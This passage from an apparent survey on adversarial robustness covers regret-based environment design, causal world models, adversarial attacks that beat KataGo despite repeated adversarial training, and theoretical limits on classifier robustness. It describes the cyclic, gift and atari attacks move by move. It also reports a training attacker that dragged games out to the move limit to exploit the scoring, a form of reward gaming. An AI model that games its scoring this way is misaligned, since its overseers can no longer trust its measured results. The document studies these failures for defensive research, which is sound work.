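How well the regret-based methods worked depended on the range of levels the adversary could find and how accurately it could measure regret. One version of each method calculated the best possible reward exactly, by solving the level with a separate program. The other estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on that level. ACCEL with exact regret was very robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the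 estimate did worse than domain randomization. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate was probably too low on the levels that mattered most.

When training started without any distinguishing levels, the standard version of ACCEL had none to copy. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels at the start. This fits the theorem's assumption that the adversary can reach those levels.

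Some regret-trained agents also had isolated failures despite good average scores. When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, these agents failed at some of them.

Estimating regret is still a weak point. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their new estimate did better, especially when combined with a method that gives the level generator more frequent feedback.

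### When some regret is unavoidable

The guarantee of near-optimal reward depends on the mouse being able to see the whole maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and −1 for reaching the wrong one. It can only guess, so its average reward is 0, while an agent that knew where the goal was would get 1. The guessing agent's regret is therefore 1, and no training can reduce it.

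If ordinary mazes worth 0.9 are added, the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes, each half the time, because regret on the ordinary mazes can never exceed 0.9. The agent could learn to solve the ordinary mazes, but it may get no practice on them and still satisfy the minimax regret objective. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for agents with a limited view allows for the problem by loosening the bound. They add the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the smallest achievable regret on the deployment levels. For a deployment made up of ordinary mazes, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the guarantee permits an agent that never solves a maze.

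Beukman and colleagues address this by playing the game in rounds. After the first round, they fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels the adversary chose. The adversary then chooses from the remaining levels, and the agent can change its behaviour only in new situations. In the example, round one fixes how the agent guesses in a T-maze, and round two trains it on ordinary mazes. They proved that each round preserves the regret achieved on earlier levels and never raises the worst-case regret on the rest.

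An approximate version, ReMiDi, was tested in a game with 64 levers, one of which was correct. In some levels, the agent could see which lever to pull. In the others, the stakes were ten times higher, so ordinary regret-based training concentrated on those. The resulting agent pulled levers more or less at random even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent was right every time it could see the answer, and it did as well as the other agent when it had to guess.

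These tests were built to produce unavoidable regret. Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods measure regret inaccurately. The better estimates needed in Keys and Chests could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi's guarantees hold only at equilibrium, and using the method requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels.

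### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know if it already does well under many shifts. The shifts they considered set a variable to a fixed value, alter it by a fixed rule, or randomly mix such changes. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly, which makes it possible to predict the effect of intervening to change one of them. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, the agent's optimal choices under all these shifts contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the reward. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

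Choices can reveal a model. Suppose a doctor must label each patient "ill" or "healthy" without an examination, and scores a point for each correct label. The doctor knows that 80% of the patients are ill, but an observer doesn't. The observer tells the doctor that a drug has cured a randomly chosen share $q$ of the patients, and asks which label the doctor would now use for different values of $q$. The best answer changes from "ill" to "healthy" when $0.8(1-q)=0.5$, or $q=0.375$. The observer can work out from that switching point alone that $0.5/(1-0.375)=80\%$ of the patients were ill before the drug.

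If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.02 points per patient, the switch may come when anywhere from 49% to 51% of patients are still ill. The observer's estimate then lies between 78.4% and 81.6%. To learn about causes, the observer can repeat the questions for a ward where everyone has been given high blood pressure. If the switching point moves, blood pressure affects the illness.

The training data must therefore contain enough information to identify these causal relations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from features and labels. Even with unlimited examples from one unchanging source, it can learn only how often each feature occurs with each label. In general, it cannot learn whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, which an agent must know to cope with changes to either. That information has to come from examples gathered under changed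 conditions or from extra assumptions.

The mouse has a similar problem when the cheese is always in the corner, because no number of such mazes can separate the effect of the cheese from that of the corner. An adversary can separate them by moving the cheese. So more data improves robustness only if some of it comes from the right interventions.

Robustness to every shift requires a model of everything that affects the reward. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to need a less complete model. Their proof doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's actions change its surroundings, as they do in a maze. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks.

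In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent is told which shift has occurred. A deployed agent usually has to infer this from its own experience. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They proved that if two environments lead an agent to the same state but require different actions there, an agent close enough to optimal in both must arrive with different memory contents in each. Training therefore has to teach the agent to notice and remember signs of a change, as well as how to respond to it. The identical T-mazes contain no such signs, so memory would not help there.

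## Go: superhuman programs that stay beatable after adversarial training

Like limit poker, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it has far too many positions for training to visit them all. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are deterministic and the only reward is a win or a loss, as Dean notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). Most versions of the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, which keeps the game finite, so an optimal strategy exists. Go therefore meets the existence and judgment conditions.

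*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect that a Go program could be made robust. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, and an attacker can choose among only a few hundred legal moves each turn. Making an image classifier robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary images, but Go is already a contest against an opponent, so robust play and strong play need not conflict. Defenders could also start with a known attack so simple that people can teach novices to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

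### How KataGo chooses its moves

The experiments used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its developer, David Wu, explained how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and runs the network on the positions that follow. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The December 2023 version was already superhuman at 64 visits.

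KataGo learns by playing against itself. Search picks better moves than the network does alone, so the network trains to predict the moves the search chose, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Unlike Cepheus, which covered every decision point in poker, KataGo learns only from positions that come up in its own games.

### The cyclic attack

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures all of it by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, and it usually has many turns to do so. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts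 a win many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the attack by training a program to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The researchers gave KataGo very little search at first and increased it as the attacker improved. An earlier attacker had exploited KataGo's habit of passing too soon, so they blocked that with a hard-coded rule to force the attacker to find a more interesting weakness.

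The cyclic attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs can beat it. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and one of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Training the attacker took 10% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also calculated this share for their own attacks, counting the computing used to train any earlier attacker that a new one started from. They point out that an attacker with as much computing as the defender could repeat the defender's training and win half the games, so an attack that uses much less computing and wins more often is a sign of a real weakness.

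### Training on hand-made positions

Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other configurations. The version released in May 2023, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

But the original attacker had trained against an older KataGo. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the May 2023 version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a cyclic attacker against the December 2023 version, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May version. This attacker won 65% of games, also at 4,096 visits. Each attacker used 13% as much computing as its defender.

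Another attacker, trained from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a different weakness. Its "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, with 6% of that version's computing. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, explains that the superko rule forbids this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker gets an extra move at a key point and saves a group of its stones that had looked lost.

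KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that switching between versions of the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he suggested that the network had overgeneralized. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the order of moves is usually different and the gift is harmless.

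The gift attacker's training also showed that even in Go, scoring can be wrong if a game ends early. The attacker learned to drag games out to a limit of 900 moves, when the training software picked a winner from the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers began counting these games as losses for the attacker and later penalized them more than ordinary losses, which finally stopped the stalling.

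In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this attacker took 9% as much computing as training KataGo, including the training of the earlier attacker it started from, which accounted for most of the total. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (days on a single graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo.

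### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried iterated adversarial training, which repeats the cycle of attack and defence. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender.

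With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, but rarely in all of them. Later defenders also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because games from every round stayed in the training data.

But new attacks kept working. The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% of the compute used for the defender, a total that includes KataGo's original training and the training of all the attackers the defender had trained against.

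The researchers also trained two attackers outside the loop, and both found new versions of the cyclic attack. The "atari" attacker, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move, won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's computing. It leads the defender to build a ring out of pairs of stones with a gap between them. These pairs are normally hard to separate, because if the attacker plays in the gap, the defender can still connect them. Late in the game, the attacker threatens to split one pair. The defender fills the gap to keep the pair connected, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move. The correct reply is to capture one of the many stones the attacker has left exposed. The other attacker, which starts by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits with 9% of the defender's computing.

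These attackers normally used 600 visits a move, but their wins did not depend on searching further ahead than the defenders. With no search, the gift attacker and the two trained outside the loop still won between 13% and 29% of games against defenders using 512 visits.

Finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders 282. In the fourth round, the attacker took 1,195 GPU-days and the defender 8. Because computing was limited, the researchers stopped training some attackers early, and those from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the defender used 16 or more visits. Those defenders could have seemed robust. But the ninth attacker beat all of them, even at high levels of search, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training.

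The final defender was still superhuman, but it had become weaker at ordinary play. The 2022 version of KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board largely by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method might fail for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits.

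The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, the attacker used 467% as much compute as the defender, because the defender was a small project and the attacker had already trained at length against KataGo. The further training alone used 73% as much. The result is therefore little evidence of how much compute it takes to attack such a network, but it shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not shrink as the transformer became a stronger player. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

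Combining convolutional and transformer layers has had some success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates the two kinds of layer. Each played the original attacker 720 times, from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%. But the attacker had not trained against either network. Training on Wu's hand-made positions had also greatly reduced KataGo's losses to this attacker, until the attacker trained further and regained much of its win rate.

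### What improved

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Most of the nine defence rounds took less than 40 GPU-days, and Wu's second set of hand-made positions worked faster than his first. Adversarial training also seems to have left fewer ways to attack. Unlike the original attacker, the cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 KataGo nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because few other shapes still worked.

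More search also helped and made some of the new attacks fail almost completely. The table shows the attackers' win rates as the defender's search increased. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Defender | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
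| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Passing first | 91% | 5% | – |

The gift attack also got much weaker with more search. According to Wu, this is because the mistake shows up within two or three moves, so a search finds it easily. A cyclic attack can take much longer to play out.

The final defender is not safe at 4,096 visits or more, even though the atari attacker's training levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days. The ninth attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, despite never having trained against a defender using more than 512. A plateau also doesn't mean that training has finished. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high levels of search.

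### Why the repairs did not carry over

To a person, all these cyclic attacks are much the same, but the programs had to learn to defend against the variants almost one by one. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

Wu thinks the number of variants is the main difficulty. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may or may not enclose a secure empty space of its own. The group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided, and nearby groups may be racing to capture or escape. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Self-play explores the same kinds of complications thoroughly for ordinary groups, but what the network learns there does not carry over well to rings, which are rare. In the Go Magic interview, he gave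 the example of a rule of thumb for judging whether an empty point inside a group protects it. If the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to the empty one, it usually does not protect the group. The rule can fail when the group loops back on itself. People are sometimes fooled by this too, but they usually understand once someone explains it.

The training attacks may also have had too little variety. All nine attackers in the loop used the cyclic attack, and each started from the one before. Wu points out that once an attacker has found a weakness that wins, training does little to push it toward a second. Changing the starting point did not reliably produce a new attack. The gift attack came from a run that started from an earlier, non-cyclic attacker, but the atari attacker had the same starting point and still ended up with a cyclic attack. An attacker that started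 as a copy of KataGo made no visible progress in 50 million training steps.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. It gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions, because the opponent always has the same strength and habits. Both players may misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to punish the mistake. This would explain why programs from several developers share the weakness.

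Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that self-play isn't the only cause. Their convolutional network learned only from a million games between strong human players, and it still lost 70% of its games against the original attacker. Rings are rare in human games too, so the common factor may be a shortage of examples. But the nine-round defender trained on plenty of rings and was still vulnerable to new ones, so I think poor generalization is the more basic problem. Training on a wider variety of attacks would help compensate, but the defender would still need many more examples than a person does.

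Go fails two of the five conditions, data and search. There were too few examples for a network that generalizes this poorly, and the training adversaries found only a small part of what later attackers could use. Board size also matters. Neither the cyclic nor the gift attack succeeded on boards smaller than 11 by 11, even though the attackers practised on them. Wu regards 8-by-8 Go as tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. A program that plays nearly perfectly leaves an attacker little to exploit, much as Cepheus does in poker, but programs are still far from perfect play on 19-by-19 boards.

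### Proposed remedies and KataGo in 2026

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust, since fixed attacks are easy to defend against. That would require a much more efficient way of finding attacks. They mention relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary does not have to produce a complete failing input, and a related method that alters the network's internal activity directly. Wu's account of the variants gives reason to doubt that this would work, because if the collection has to cover every combination of features, even a far more efficient attack algorithm may not be enough.

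Another suggestion is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different opponents, or with the method used to train the Stratego program DeepNash. Either might expose the program to the cyclic attack during training, without researchers supplying examples, and so remove the weakness. DeepNash's wins at Stratego do not show whether its method would do this in Go.

A third option is to let the defender keep learning after release, so that it can adapt while someone is still developing an attack. This changes the threat model, because the attacker no longer has a fixed program to study. It might work for an online service that can train on every game played against it, but not for a copy of KataGo that the attacker has downloaded.

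KataGo's own defence still relies on examples that people add by hand. In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can still cause a failure.

KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Those are improvements in average play, which have not protected Go programs from adversarial attacks in the past. Someone would have to train an attacker against the new networks to find out whether they are more robust.

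信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he won the second game by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and then protecting his lead. This was a win by good play, with no sign of a cyclic or gift attack.

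In August, Ke Jie, who lost all three games against AlphaGo in 2017, described the opposite approach on a livestream. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people had learned from deliberately weak programs how to beat the strongest ones by "playing dumb", making messy moves that draw the program into a losing position. By his account, a person can win this way even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. His remarks don't show how well the trick works against the latest KataGo, which has trained on many such positions.

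## Gaussian clouds and spheres: how much data robustness needs

Nobody can calculate how many examples would make a Go program robust, because nobody can describe mathematically which positions it will face. Theorists instead invent problems whose distribution they know exactly, so that they can prove whether a robust classifier exists and how many examples a learner needs to find one.

### Two Gaussian clouds

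Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds in $d$ dimensions. Each point has $d$ numerical features. The clouds are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, each $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Each feature of a point equals the centre's value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier has to tell which cloud a point came from, and the adversary may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$.

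Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions, every feature of the centre is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 6, so the noise in any single feature is much larger than the signal. A learner sees one example from the first cloud and uses its 10,000 numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier assigns a new point to the first cloud if the point's weighted sum is positive.

Each weight is mostly noise, but it is unrelated to the noise in the new point, so most of it cancels in the total. The small contributions from the centre all have the same sign and add up. For points from the first cloud, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, with the total falling below zero only 0.3% of the time.

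As in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the adversary shifts every feature against the sign of its weight. With shifts of 0.25, the total falls by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about 48,500. The attack therefore takes about 12,100 off a total that averages 10,000, and the classifier fails on 72% of points.

A robust classifier does exist. If the weights equal the centre, their absolute values add up to only 10,000, and the same attack subtracts 2,500. The remaining 7,500 is more than 12 standard deviations above zero.

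A learner can approximate these weights by averaging examples. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Resisting a given attack requires reducing this noise to a fixed level, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow with the fourth root of $d$, which is about the most noise at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy then grows with $\sqrt d$. The table repeats the calculation for larger problems, again with shifts of 0.25.

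| Dimension | Noise per feature | Examples for 1% ordinary error | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 1 | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 1 | about 170 |

In general, averaging needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. For 10,000 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 100 and $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is 6.25, close to the 5 in the table.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. If the number of examples is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about the same as always giving one answer. With so few examples, even the best estimate of the centre is small in every feature. The adversary can subtract that estimate from points in the first cloud and add it to points in the second, which removes everything the learner has learned about the difference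 between them.

The lower bound is loose for small problems. With the constants in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), it rules out nothing for shifts of 0.25 until the dimension $d$ reaches about four million. But the number of examples needed does grow with the square root of the dimension, including for transformers that learn from examples in their prompt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a similar problem, one example is enough for near-optimal ordinary accuracy, while near-optimal robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$.

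The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, Schmidt and colleagues made every feature exactly 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounded each feature back to 1 or −1 needed no extra examples, because rounding removes small shifts. This may explain why networks resist small changes better in images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, than in colour photographs.

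### Extra examples without labels

Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues trained a first classifier on a few labelled examples, used it to label a large unlabelled set, and then averaged over that set as if the labels were correct. In the 10,000-dimensional problem, a classifier trained on one example would get 99.7% of these labels right. The few wrong labels slightly weaken the signal, and the noise averages out almost as well as it would with correct labels.

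Their proof holds even if the first classifier is wrong up to a third of the time. It guarantees high robust accuracy with 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the labelled examples otherwise needed, and this factor does not grow with the dimension. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion. If only a tenth of the unlabelled set is relevant to the task, however, the method needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as many examples in total.

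Adversarial training can therefore meet the data requirement in the cloud problem. The amount of data needed grows more slowly than the dimension, and unlabelled inputs are often cheap to collect.

### One reliable feature among many weak ones

More data does not help when the most useful information is also the easiest to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes such a problem, similar to the one on which Balcan and colleagues' adversarial training kept cycling. The label is 1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the many weak features is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and an $\eta$ of 0.03, each one is almost useless on its own, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

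An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06, or $2\eta$, can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. The same shift is small for the reliable feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

Suppose a classifier has 99% ordinary accuracy, so it makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples. The reliable feature is misleading in 500 of the 10,000 examples. Even if all 100 mistakes are among those 500, the classifier gets the other 400 right, so it follows the weak features 80% of the time when they conflict with the reliable one.

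The adversary then attacks all 10,000 examples. The 9,500 with a correct reliable feature now look like examples of the opposite class whose reliable feature is misleading. The classifier follows the weak features on 80% of these, which now gives the wrong answer, so it gets only 1,900 right. The other 500 look like typical examples of the opposite class, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Its robust accuracy is 19%, and distributing the original 100 mistakes in any other way would make it lower.

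In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $r$ and the classifier's ordinary error is $e$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-r}\,e.$$

For $r=0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99.9% ordinary accuracy has at most 1.9% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

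This trade-off is unavoidable when the reliable feature is imperfect and the adversary can shift the weak features by at least $2\eta$. If the reliable feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect ordinary and robust accuracy. If the shifts were smaller than $2\eta$, attacked examples would no longer look exactly like the other class. Given enough weak features, a classifier could then use them when their average was very close to $\eta$ or $-\eta$ and use the reliable feature otherwise, which would give it near-perfect ordinary accuracy and about 95% robust accuracy.

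An adversary that can shift features by $\eta$ can bring the average of the weak features to zero in both classes, so no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. The existence condition therefore fails here, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both, the highest robust accuracy possible.

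The result also depends on scoring an attacked example against the label it had before the attack. Nearly all natural examples that look like the attacked ones belong to the opposite class, so the data supports the answer that is counted as wrong. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the classifier's answer with the true class of the attacked example. The two definitions agree whenever small changes never alter the true class. Keeping the old label makes sense if the weak features are faint pixel patterns that people ignore, but not if they are part of what defines the class.

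### Why errors are close by in high dimensions

In some high-dimensional problems, almost every input is close to a mistake even when the error rate is tiny. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

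The explanation is concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Whichever direction we call north, 99.7% of the sphere's surface lies no more than 0.134 above or below the equator.

Suppose a classifier's mistakes fill a cap around the north pole covering 1% of the surface. The cap then extends down to a height of about 0.10, which is close to the equator and therefore to most points. No other shape with the same area would keep the mistakes farther from the average point, a result known as an isoperimetric inequality.

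If $\mu$ is the error rate, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest mistake is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions this gives:

| Error rate | Standard deviations | Average distance to nearest mistake, at most |
|---|---|---|
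| $10^{-2}$ | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| $10^{-11}$ | 6.71 | 0.30 |

Reducing the error rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-11}$ makes mistakes 100,000 times rarer but increases the distance by only 0.09. Doubling the distance from 0.30 to 0.60 would require an error rate below $10^{-40}$. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

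This limit doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because there are no errors for points to be close to. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid. It is perfect exactly when 500 numbers that describe the ellipsoid all lie between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, the network met this requirement and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With one million, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$, which is too low for random testing to detect.

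The researchers also started with a perfect network and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Adversarial training at least targets the worst case directly.

### Other distributions

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar limit for a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussian clouds. If a classifier errs on a share $e$ of a class with noise $\sigma$, its robust accuracy on that class falls quickly once the attacker can move inputs farther than

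$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/e)}.$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. In the 10,000-dimensional cloud problem, the critical distance for any classifier with 0.3% error is about 20. If the attacker can move inputs by 40, a fifth of the distance between the two centres, such a classifier is right at most 0.5% of the time. The classifier with ideal weights has an error of about $10^{-62}$, so its critical distance is about 100, half the distance between the centres.

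Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They took a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within a distance $\epsilon$ of an image that the classifier labels differently, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

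Here $U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density it would have if spread evenly over all possible images. For $\epsilon=10$, a visually small change to a large photograph, the probability is above 99% if $U$ is below $10^{272}$.

Real images can easily exceed even this enormous threshold, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose an image consists of 200,000 numbers, and for half of them, the neighbouring values limit each number to a tenth of its range. This alone makes $U$ about $10^{100{,}000}$, which is too large for the formula to guarantee anything.

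High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a problem hard. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by replacing each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels. This quadruples the dimension, but the best possible robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the limits in their theorems, but an attacker can then alter ordinary images so that it answers "don't know".

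### How concentrated real images are

Measurements on real images suggest that geometry allows much more robustness than ordinary networks achieve. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of handwritten digits at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits as a whole. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to its mistakes was only 1.3. If its mistakes had been arranged like the constructed set, the network would have been about five times as robust by this measure without being any more accurate.

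Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general way to estimate concentration from samples. On most of the image benchmarks they tested, the best robust models were far less robust than concentration would allow, so concentration cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples.

A trained model may not be able to reach that limit. The estimate counts any set of images of the right size as possible mistakes, even a set that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limit is unrealistic because it ignores the labels. Even if a classifier can reach the limit, finding it may take far too much computation.

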